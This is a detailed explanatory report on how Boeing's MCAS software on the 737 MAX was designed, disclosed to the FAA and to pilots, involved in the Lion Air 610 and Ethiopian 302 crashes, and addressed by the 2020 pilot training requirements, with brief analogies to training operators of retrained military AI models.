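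The hazard rating mattered because, under the FAA's guidance, no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. With the lower rating, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor. The design's safety therefore depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and Boeing later asked the FAA to let it omit the system from their manuals. Boeing had some basis for assuming that pilots would react in time, since they were trained to handle a runaway stabilizer. But two pilots in a simulator were very little evidence for that assumption, and the result from one of them contradicted it.

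In December 2015, an engineer and authorized representative asked whether a single failed sensor could affect MCAS, but the design stayed the same. Teal told committee staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react.

### How MCAS became more powerful

In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees briefed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the office that decides on pilot training and publishes the Flight Standardization Board's reports. They told the group, correctly at the time, that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound).

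Boeing's test pilots later found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speeds. On March 30, 2016, the program's leaders approved a redesign, which changed MCAS in two ways:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could activate | About Mach 0.6 to 0.8 | About Mach 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Largest movement of the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The new speed range covered nearly all of the MAX's flying, including the speeds around takeoff and landing. The stabilizer presumably had to move farther because of the lower speeds. The force on a stabilizer grows with the square of the airspeed, so at a given altitude, an aircraft flying a third as fast gets about a ninth of the force from the same movement. But a stabilizer that can move four times as far is much harder for pilots to overcome if the software moves it by mistake.

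A few hours after the leaders approved the redesign, Forkner emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, the book that tells pilots how the aircraft's systems work. He described MCAS as "completely transparent" to pilots and said it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

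The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of the redesign when he wrote the email, though the timing looks damning. The staff were unable to interview him. Two program leaders said only that someone should have told him, and his later messages suggest that nobody had.

In June 2016, a test pilot reported that the redesigned MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft (adjust its stabilizer). An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. When asked whether the pilot's problem was a safety issue, an engineer said he didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

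Participants in a review meeting on June 22 decided on a small fix to the activation threshold. They expected other systems to react to a failed sensor too and considered MCAS "small in comparison", so they saw no need to redesign it for that case or run more flight tests. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. In the crashes, a failed sensor caused repeated activations that the crews could not overcome.

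### The Level B finding and the "shocker alert"

According to Teal, the FAA could not set the training level until pilots had flown the aircraft through T1, T2 and T3, the board's tests of handling and of the proposed training. On August 16, 2016, the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally approved Level B. Forkner told colleagues that the program's managers were "VERY happy" and that the approval assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

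That condition should have brought MCAS back to the evaluators' attention. They had approved the training partly because they believed MCAS worked only in high-speed wind-up turns, but Boeing had abandoned that version in a redesign four months earlier.

On November 15, 2016, while flying a MAX simulator, Forkner found out that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2. He wrote to a colleague on his team that it was "running rampant in the sim on me" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told him or Forkner. A senior engineer then confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could activate outside wind-up turns.

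These messages suggest that Forkner had probably believed what he told the FAA earlier that year, since he had no obvious reason to fake surprise to a colleague. However, they also indicate that from that day he knew the FAA was relying on outdated information, which his team was responsible for correcting.

Boeing admitted that Forkner did not tell the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS's wider speed range. He did not mention it even when an official from the group asked him about the simulator flight soon afterwards. Two days after the messages, the group sent Boeing a draft of its report on the MAX. Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to delete such references. The group agreed, still believing his reason was true.

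Manufacturers must include the systems information from the group's report in their manuals and training materials, so removing MCAS from the report helped keep it out of those too. The report, published on July 5, 2017, about two months after the first passenger flights, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Airlines' manuals did not describe the system either, and the MAX flew with these manuals and this training until the first crash, in October 2018.

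### Which FAA offices knew

The FAA's certification staff decided whether the MAX was airworthy, and its Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how to train MAX pilots. The two groups had different managers and dealt with different teams at Boeing. Boeing told the certification staff that MCAS would operate over a wider speed range but did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which learned of it only after the first crash.

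| Information | Certification staff | Aircraft Evaluation Group |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS existed | Yes | Yes |
| MCAS could activate at low speeds | Yes | Not until after the first crash |
| A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react | No | No |

Boeing said that FAA staff had seen the redesigned MCAS at work during certification flights. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that examined the certification, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's expansion. The panel also concluded that FAA engineers would not have learned key details, such as MCAS's inputs and the limits of its authority, from these documents. Boeing had spread information about MCAS among groups that rarely shared what they knew.

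By November 2016, the FAA had also delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It originally kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated those too, in December 2016 and January 2017. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular certification issues with the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

If the Aircraft Evaluation Group had known the full facts, it might have required simulator training, or it might have kept Level B training and added a page on MCAS. Boeing's employees clearly feared a simulator requirement. Even with only the added page, pilots would have known that the system existed.

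The same split could easily occur with a retrained weapon. The engineers who test a new version and the staff who train its operators often work in different organizations, so a developer could tell the engineers about a change without telling the trainers. Version-specific qualification would need a way to ensure that both groups are working from the same version.

### Boeing's reasons and the replies to them

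Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee in 2019 that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and not "educate them on the system details". This reasoning has some merit, because pilots can't remember every function of a modern airliner, and a manual that covers everything can make important information hard to find. The FAA also recognizes this risk in its guidance.

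The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that the 2013 email mentions cost and training impact but not overloading pilots. One email can't prove that nobody was concerned about overloading pilots, and employees may have come to believe that was the reason. But Boeing seems to have decided how to present MCAS before it considered what pilots would need to know about it.

Another reason for the omission was that ordinary pilots were expected never to encounter MCAS. This was reasonable for the original design, which acted only in a test maneuver when its sensor worked. After the redesign, it was wrong about the speeds at which MCAS could act. For both versions, it was also a mistake to consider only normal operation, because a failed sensor could activate MCAS at any time, including in ordinary flight. The manuals should have warned pilots about this.

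Boeing also expected a pilot who met an unwanted activation to treat it as a runaway stabilizer, whatever the cause. A pilot who did so would not need to know about MCAS. This is Boeing's strongest argument, because good emergency procedures often work without a diagnosis. But it depends on pilots recognizing the symptom quickly, and Boeing's own simulator trial had given the company reason to doubt that all of them would. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that pilots should first meet such emergencies in a simulator, not with passengers on board.

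Some people at the airlines knew about MCAS. The 2014 presentation to Southwest included two slides on the original version, but the airline did not pass the information on to its pilots. In January 2019, three months after the first crash, Boeing still told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material were valid. By October, one of its chief engineers had acknowledged that pilots wanted more information and said that Boeing would put it in the manuals. In January 2020, the company recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, which it had spent most of a decade trying to avoid.

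### The criminal cases

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps its promises. *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), from the aviation news service AIN, breaks this down into $1.77 billion for Boeing's airline customers (about 70 percent of the total), $500 million for the families of crash victims and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

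Boeing admitted that Forkner and a colleague had knowingly deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group from November 2016 until December 2018, partly for the company's benefit, and promised not to contradict those facts in public. The admission is good evidence of what the group was told, especially since it went against Boeing's interests. It is weaker evidence about who else was responsible, because limiting the conspiracy to two employees suited a company that wanted to protect its senior managers, and no court tested the admission at a trial.

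Boeing did not admit that the fraud caused the crashes. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, reports that a federal court has since recognized victims of the crime under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which covers people whom an offense has directly and proximately harmed. The judge addressed causation only to decide the families' rights in the case, so the order does not have the weight of a jury's verdict on who caused the deaths.

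Prosecutors also charged Forkner over an alleged scheme to defraud Boeing's airline customers, and a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove the charges beyond a reasonable doubt. It does not mean that the FAA had accurate information, and it does not cancel Boeing's admission, which Forkner was not a party to. Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors doubted that he meant to deceive, that airlines were his target, or something else.

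The U.S. Department of Justice later found that Boeing had broken the 2021 deal by failing to build an adequate program for preventing and detecting fraud. This finding concerned the company's conduct after the crashes and adds nothing to what is known about MCAS. Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge in return for further payments and reforms, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Families of the victims asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal. Boeing has admitted to the conspiracy, but the prosecutions of the company and of Forkner both ended without a conviction.

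## What the crash investigations found about the crews' knowledge

Between October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to move the stabilizer on three airline flights. One landed safely and two crashed. The investigations offer some evidence on Boeing's runaway-stabilizer argument and on whether it mattered that pilots had not heard of the software.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, covers the two Indonesian flights. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses the preliminary accident reports to compare the two Indonesian flights and the Ethiopian flight.

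### What a faulty sensor did in the cockpit

On all three flights, the angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side read too high, by about 20 degrees on the Indonesian flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Several systems besides MCAS used this reading. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is close to a stall, started around liftoff and ran for most of each flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays also differed from the first officer's, and messages appeared about the disagreement.

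These warnings began while the flaps were still out, when MCAS can't operate. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for up to nine or ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS started again. They could also set two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor and left them to trim by hand.

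Nothing in the cockpit connected the stall warning, the conflicting instruments and the dropping nose. Pilots of earlier 737s would have expected one clue, an AOA DISAGREE message that appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ. Boeing's certified design included this message on every MAX, but its subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air, the airline in the first crash, had not chosen. KNKT found that neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error before the MAX entered service. Boeing later reviewed the error, decided that it did not affect safety and left the correction for the next update of the display software.

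Pilots did not know about this second software difference, and at first neither did Boeing. A pilot who remembered the message from an earlier 737 could reasonably take its absence to mean that the sensors agreed. The operator of a retrained weapon could make the same mistake if a new version stopped flagging something the old version flagged.

### The crew that recovered

On October 28, 2018, a maintenance engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX after repeated faults with the captain's instruments. The replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal it. That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta.

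The captain had discussed the fault and the repair with the engineer before departure. When the stick shaker started, he handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. KNKT thought the conversation may have helped him find the problem quickly.

After the flaps came in, the aircraft failed three times to climb as it should. A third pilot, traveling in the cockpit's observer seat, warned that it was diving. The first officer said the controls were too heavy to hold. The captain noticed that the stabilizer was trimming nose-down by itself and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. He then turned the motor back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim.

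This flight partly supports Boeing's argument. The crew had never heard of MCAS but still found the right procedure. However, they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize and understand the problem, and they had a third pilot to watch the aircraft while they worked.

The captain had applied the right remedy but misunderstood the failure. In his report to the airline, he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction" and suspected a difference in airspeed. Speed trim was presumably the closest explanation he could find in what he had learned. Boeing employees had chosen in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as speed trim.

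After landing, he recorded in the maintenance log the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the pressure in the system that gives the controls their feel. He left out the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the airspeed problem. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and his use of the cutout switches, which he had already returned to normal. KNKT attributed these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were related.

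The engineer in Jakarta therefore looked for a fault in the altitude readings. He flushed the lines that carry air pressure to the instruments, ran a test and released the aircraft. He skipped a required leak test, but neither of the troubleshooting procedures for the reported disagreements would have led him to check the angle-of-attack sensor's values. If the captain had known that one such sensor could make the aircraft trim itself nose-down, he would have had a good reason to mention it.

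Pilots are supposed to report a stick shaker and a runaway stabilizer whatever they think caused them, so the omission of MCAS doesn't fully excuse the log entry. The decision to fly on was also unusual. Boeing had records of 27 stick shaker events on 737s between 2001 and 2018. Eighteen of those crews turned back, and only five, including this one, flew on to their destination.

### Lion Air flight 610

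The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board and a new crew. Both pilots had more than 5,000 hours of experience, most of it on 737s. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous flight's problems before takeoff, although the log listed some of them.

The stick shaker started at liftoff, and the first officer soon reported that the airspeeds and then the altitudes disagreed. About a minute into the flight, the captain told him to carry out the memory items for unreliable airspeed, steps pilots must know by heart. He did not, and more than three and a half minutes passed before he found the checklist and started reading it.

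When the flaps were fully retracted, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so the crew had stopped it, probably by accident. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps again, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of why. Pilots who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted might well have left them extended.

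Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered each activation with electric trim and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer read the checklist for unreliable airspeed, a reasonable choice given the alerts on the displays. But one step required the pilots to compare airspeeds once the aircraft was stable and in trim, and MCAS kept it from being either. The two airspeeds also differed by only about 15 knots, below the checklist's 20-knot threshold for identifying an unreliable one.

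The crew of flight 610 never reached the runaway stabilizer checklist, which contained the right remedy. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize continuous nose-down movement as a runaway. On this flight, the movement stopped whenever the captain trimmed, then resumed a few seconds later, so it didn't look much like a runaway. Pilots had learned the procedure on the previous generation of the 737, but their transition training for the MAX did not cover it again.

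At about 6:31 a.m. the captain asked the first officer to fly. He did not mention that the nose kept dropping or that he had been trimming against it. The stabilizer then stood at 5.4 units on the trim scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The flight recorder captured the next minute:

| Seconds after the first officer took control | Automatic nose-down trim | His nose-up trim in response | Position after the automatic trim | His pull on the column |
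|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not reported |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

The captain had usually trimmed the nose up for about as long as MCAS had trimmed it down. The first officer trimmed up for about 10 seconds in total, compared with 23 seconds of nose-down trim, and relied on pulling back on the control column. He pulled with up to 103 pounds of force, but by then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea a minute after he took control, killing everyone on board.

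KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing about the trim. He may not have realized how much he was trimming, he may have been too busy, or he may have assumed that the first officer would feel the need to trim. The captain had learned during the flight how to keep the aircraft under control, and the first officer had to start from the beginning. A name and short description of the failure would at least have made what the captain had learned easier to pass on.

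The investigators also criticized the crew's performance. The first officer's training records contained repeated remarks about his aircraft handling, his situational awareness and his choice of checklists. Lion Air had given him briefings and further practice, but these did not solve the problem. The captain's records included remarks about teamwork. The two pilots did not divide the work clearly, and they did not declare an emergency, so the controller kept giving them headings to fly, including eight after they reported a flight control problem. Pilots with these weaknesses had still passed their checks and were flying passengers, so a safe design has to allow for them.

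### What the November 2018 bulletin changed

After the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing nose-down trim caused by a faulty angle-of-attack sensor and instructing pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that added similar information to the MAX's flight manual, including effects such as the growing force on the column as the trim kept returning. The FAA also instructed pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

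This was roughly Level A differences training, as neither document required pilots to practice the procedure or pass a check on it.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board. Both angle-of-attack sensors read normally during the takeoff roll. Shortly after liftoff, the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees, and the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts started. After the flaps retracted and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

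According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian crew then discussed the cutout switches and set them shortly afterwards. They reached the procedure in the bulletin after two activations, while the crew of flight 610 had not reached it after more than 20. This is the best sign that disclosure helped, but it isn't conclusive, because 737 pilots already learned the runaway stabilizer procedure and the Ethiopian crew could have remembered it from that training.

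Even so, the procedure did not prevent the crash. The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also left the stabilizer in its nose-down position and disconnected the electric trim that could have moved it back. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, they tried to trim by hand and found that it was not working. Trimming by hand probably failed because air loads make the hand wheel hard to turn at high speed when the stabilizer is far out of trim.

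About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably no longer in the cutout position. Restoring the motor also reactivated MCAS, which moved the stabilizer nose-down again five seconds later. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing everyone on board.

Turning the motor back on went against the directive, which told pilots to leave it off. But the pilots had followed the main instruction and still could not relieve the force on the column. In the NTSB's summary of the runaway stabilizer procedure, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottles, set the cutout switches, and then trim by hand. Trimming by hand is difficult if the aircraft is already badly out of trim, so a crew would do better to use the electric trim until the column feels light, and only then cut off the motor.

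A bulletin could explain this order in a sentence, but it is much harder for a pilot to learn from reading how heavy the column gets, how long to hold the trim switch, and how quickly the next activation comes. The crew seems to have had the right procedure but not the timing and feel it required. Disclosure may therefore have improved their diagnosis of the failure more than their handling of it, though one flight can't establish this.

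### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Investigators never agreed on how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report on flight 302, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, on December 23, 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a wrong angle-of-attack reading. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* notes that this explanation concentrates solely on MCAS. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, also blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with the software early enough, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

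The Ethiopian bureau left the American investigators' comments on the draft out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself on December 27. Four weeks later, the NTSB (2023) added objections to several findings and repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, whose help Ethiopia had requested, also published a separate statement, *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023).

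Both sides had interests to protect, though this doesn't show that either was wrong. The NTSB is independent of Boeing and the FAA, but it is an American agency commenting on an American manufacturer. The Ethiopian bureau belongs to the transport ministry of a government that owns the airline.

Their positions are also closer than the public argument suggests. The NTSB itself criticized Boeing's assumptions about pilots in 2019. At the time, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between those assumptions and the crews' real experience, and the NTSB stressed that it had not analyzed the pilots' actions. A study of human performance would not have to blame the pilots. It could find that the alerts were confusing or the bulletin was inadequate, which would count against Boeing and the regulators.

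This is a serious gap for the question of training, because whether the bulletin was enough depends on what each pilot had read, how the airline had taught it, what they remembered and whether they had ever practiced it. If the NTSB is right that the investigation neglected human performance, the account of the pilots is incomplete for the crash that best tests whether telling pilots about the software is enough without practice.

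### What Boeing assumed about pilots' reactions

According to KNKT, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. People sometimes put the figure at about four seconds because they include the time a pilot takes to recognize the failure. FAA guidance on automatic flight guidance systems allows at least one second for recognition and then at least three more before the recovery begins.

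That guidance sets the minimum time evaluators should wait before starting the recovery in a test, so that the test isn't too easy. It is a weak basis for predicting that real crews will need no more time than that.

By KNKT's figures, MCAS would move the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds at its normal rate, or about 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have to reverse about 1.1 degrees of movement, while one who took ten seconds would have to reverse the full 2.5 degrees, which the stabilizer reaches in a little over nine seconds.

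Boeing had seen a response that slow from one of the two test pilots in its 2012 simulator trial. The pilots were flying a wind-up turn with the original, weaker MCAS, so the trial doesn't show how an airline pilot would respond in an ordinary climb. But a test pilot who knows that a failure is coming should normally react faster than an airline crew that isn't expecting one.

The two Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds of the first MCAS activation, as most pilots would when the nose drops. But on flight 610, the captain did not use the electric trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds, and he took eight seconds the second time. The pilots didn't know the system existed, so they were responding to the force on the column. Whether Boeing's assumption held therefore depends on which response is measured, and only trimming or using the cutout switches dealt with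 the cause.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognize the movement easily, relieve the column force immediately, and follow the memorized procedure. The NTSB found that these assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing's tests of them were flawed because they did not simulate the failed sensor. The company moved the simulator's stabilizer directly, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop, but had no stick shaker or disagreement alerts.

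Those pilots faced a much easier problem than the accident crews, who had several alerts that pointed to other checklists. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus, in 2009. French investigators concluded that its crew could not identify the fault or the right procedure from the messages on their displays. In its 2019 recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure before they assume that pilots will respond correctly.

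### Weighing the omission against other causes

MCAS's reliance on a single sensor mattered more than what the pilots knew. If the software had compared the two sensors and shut down when they disagreed, it would not have pushed the nose down on any of the three flights.

The safety analysis helps explain why Boeing did not catch this. After the 2012 trial, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous" in extreme maneuvers but as "major", one step lower, in normal flight. KNKT pointed out that the "major" rating meant Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses. One of them traces the effects of each component's failure and could have identified the single sensor as a weakness. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots reassess the failure in a simulator after the 2016 redesign and kept its rating. But KNKT found that the simulator tests never moved the stabilizer the full 2.5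 degrees that the redesign allowed.

The table gives a rough judgment of how much difference each change would have made, assuming that everything else stayed the same:

| Change | Flight 610 | Flight 302 |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS shuts down when the sensors disagree | Almost certainly no crash | Almost certainly no crash |
| Engineers install a properly aligned sensor | Almost certainly no crash | No effect, as the sensor failed after takeoff |
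| Previous crew reports every symptom | Probably no crash, if engineers had found the fault | No effect |
| Fewer or clearer alerts | Better chance of recovery | Better chance of recovery |
| Manuals describe MCAS and its sensor | Better chance of recovery, and of a fuller report the night before | Uncertain, as the bulletin already described the symptoms |
| Pilots practice the failure in a simulator | Better chance of recovery | Better chance of recovery |

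The lack of disclosure therefore looks like a contributing factor in the first crash. Disclosure would have helped at several points, including the repair, the use of the flaps and the handover between the pilots, but nobody can be sure it would have been enough at any of them. The second crash gives less support than the first for disclosure alone and more for practice.

Training still matters when the design is at fault, because Boeing's own hazard rating relied on a correct response from the pilots.

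### What three flights can show about training

Accident investigations are good at showing that an assumption is false. If a few crews did not respond as Boeing expected, it was unsafe to count on that response, even if many others might have managed it. Investigators can also establish the order of events to within a second and check what was in the manuals and what wasn't.

The crash investigations are a poor measure of how much a given kind of training would have helped. Only one crew recovered, and it differed from the others in several ways. Its captain knew about the sensor replacement, had a third pilot sitting behind him, and switched off the trim motor while manual trim still worked. He had no more information about MCAS than the crew of flight 610, so disclosure can't explain why one Lion Air crew recovered and the other didn't. The Ethiopian crew had the bulletin, but their sensor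 had a much larger error, and the pilots and flight conditions were also different.

Investigators also can't tell from a recording what a pilot was thinking. The captain of flight 610 gave short answers on the voice recorder, which could mean that he was confused, busy or concentrating on a task he had under control. Nor can investigators distinguish a pilot who read a bulletin and forgot it from one who never read it, unless somebody asked the pilot about it beforehand.

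Finally, three flights are too few to show how many ordinary crews would have recovered. That rate matters a great deal to anyone choosing between a bulletin and a simulator session, though even if only one crew in ten failed to land safely after reading a bulletin, that would be far too many for an airline. To estimate the recovery rate, researchers would need to put many pilots through the same failure, with the same alerts, after different amounts of training.

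## How pilots were tested and trained on the corrected 737 MAX software

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. Before U.S. airlines could fly it again, Boeing had to correct the software and the FAA had to decide what pilots should learn about the correction. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, so MCAS no longer acts on a single wrong reading. The Flight Standardization Board evaluated versions P11.1, P12.1 and P12.1.2 of the software for the flight control computer, which runs MCAS and parts of the autopilot.

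The board tested pilots on successive versions of the software, which is roughly what a military would have to do with a retrained weapon. But the board was not trying to estimate how many ordinary crews would recover from a failure.

### Comparing two software versions

According to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020), issued that November as Revision 17, the board repeated its T2 test in March 2019. Pilots fly this handling test with no training on the candidate aircraft. The base aircraft was a 737-800, an NG model, and the candidate was a MAX 8 running software version P11.1. The board concluded that the results confirmed those of its original T2 test in August 2016.

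The same month, it ran T1 on the new version, P12.1. T1 normally shows whether pilots can move to a new variant after reading or classroom instruction at most. This time only the software had changed. The board found P11.1 and P12.1 functionally equivalent for handling and pilot training.

This finding is easy to believe because Boeing wanted to change how MCAS responds to bad sensor data, and pilots flying with good data should hardly notice such a change. A noticeable difference might have meant that the fix had also made normal handling worse.

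However, a finding that P12.1 needed no more training than P11.1 could not establish that the training for P11.1 had been enough. Pilots had qualified on P11.1 and the earlier P10.0 with manuals that did not mention MCAS, and by March 2019 there was good reason to think the P11.1 training had been inadequate.

A military could make the same mistake with a retrained model. Suppose operators do as well with version 5 of a target-recognition model as they did with version 4. If they accepted too many of version 4's wrong marks, version 5 would pass the comparison with the same weakness, and so would later versions. Somebody has to check the operators against a fixed standard from time to time, as well as against their performance with the previous version.

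### The 2019 draft and the 2020 requirement

The FAA posted a draft of new training requirements on April 16, 2019, about five weeks after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. According to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* (2019), the draft would have required airlines to teach pilots what MCAS was, how it worked, how it could fail and what alerts would appear. This material would have been part of every kind of course, including differences training and regular refresher training. The draft did not require simulator training. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the FAA board considered computer and classroom instruction adequate for pilots who had flown earlier 737s.

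According to World of Aviation (2019), pilots would have taken a Boeing course on the "737 MAX Speed Trim System, including the MCAS function", and read a bulletin, a revised handbook and an updated checklist for a speed trim failure. Boeing was now telling pilots about MCAS by name, though it still introduced it as part of speed trim.

This was much more than pilots had received in 2017, but not much more than the bulletin the Ethiopian crew already had. A computer course can't teach the timing and feel that crew seems to have lacked.

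The review's narrow scope helps to explain the result. AVweb noted that the board had looked only at training related to the software enhancements, and that Boeing had not yet submitted its final software for certification. A short course is reasonable training for a small software change, but whether ordinary crews can manage the aircraft when the stabilizer runs away is a much larger question, and the software change was only part of it.

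The FAA twice gave the public more time to comment on its proposed MAX training. Broderick, in *FAA requests more comments on proposed MAX MCAS training*, reported a third comment period, which ran until May 15, 2019. The FAA published no final revision that year. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training. That October, AIN reported a new draft that included simulator exercises, and the FAA made it final two weeks after comments closed.

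| | Draft of April 2019 | Revision 17, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The modified MCAS, before Boeing submitted the final package | P12.1.2 |
| What the board reviewed | Training related to the software changes | The software, revised emergency checklists and all of the proposed training |
| Ground training on MCAS | Required | Required |
| Full flight simulator | Not required | Five exercises |

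Judging by the version numbers, P12.1 to P12.1.2 was a smaller change than P11.1 to P12.1, but the FAA required far more training after it. Most of the increase probably came from the wider review and from what regulators had learned about the crashes rather than from the last code change.

### The five simulator exercises

Revision 17 requires ground training on seven checklists, including those for a runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed and disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors. Pilots also learn what P12.1.2 does differently. For example, the autopilot now disconnects in some situations where it previously did not, and the flight director bars may temporarily disappear.

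Pilots then fly these exercises in one of the two highest grades of full flight simulator:

| Exercise | Who flies it | What pilots see or practice |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS activates near or in a stall, with the flaps up and the autopilot off | Each pilot | The stabilizer moves nose-down as the stall approaches and nose-up again during the recovery |
| The stabilizer runs away | Each pilot | Using electric trim to lighten the column before cutting off the motor, then each way of trimming by hand |
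| Normal flying with manual trim | Each pilot | Trimming by hand during an approach, a go-around and a level-off |
| The software detects a faulty stabilizer command | Either pilot | How the existing out-of-trim warning light now works, ending with a landing |
| An angle-of-attack sensor reads too high during takeoff | Either pilot | The resulting sounds, vibration and conflicting displays, and a go-around with the false reading |

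For the runaway stabilizer exercise, the FAA now tells instructors to stress that pilots should try to reduce the force on the column with the electric trim before they cut off the motor. This is the step that might have helped the Ethiopian crew most. Practicing it in a simulator also teaches pilots how heavy the column gets and how long it takes to relieve the force.

The takeoff exercise comes closest to what the accident crews faced. Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS failure had moved the stabilizer without triggering the other warnings. In the new exercise, a single faulty sensor produces the whole set of warnings, and the pilots must work out which to believe.

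None of the five exercises reproduces an entire accident, because the corrected software should not activate MCAS when one sensor fails. Pilots practice the false warnings and the runaway stabilizer separately, so they would have to combine the two skills themselves if another fault caused both at once. They also know roughly what is about to happen in each exercise, so doing well doesn't prove that they would recognize the same problem on a routine flight.

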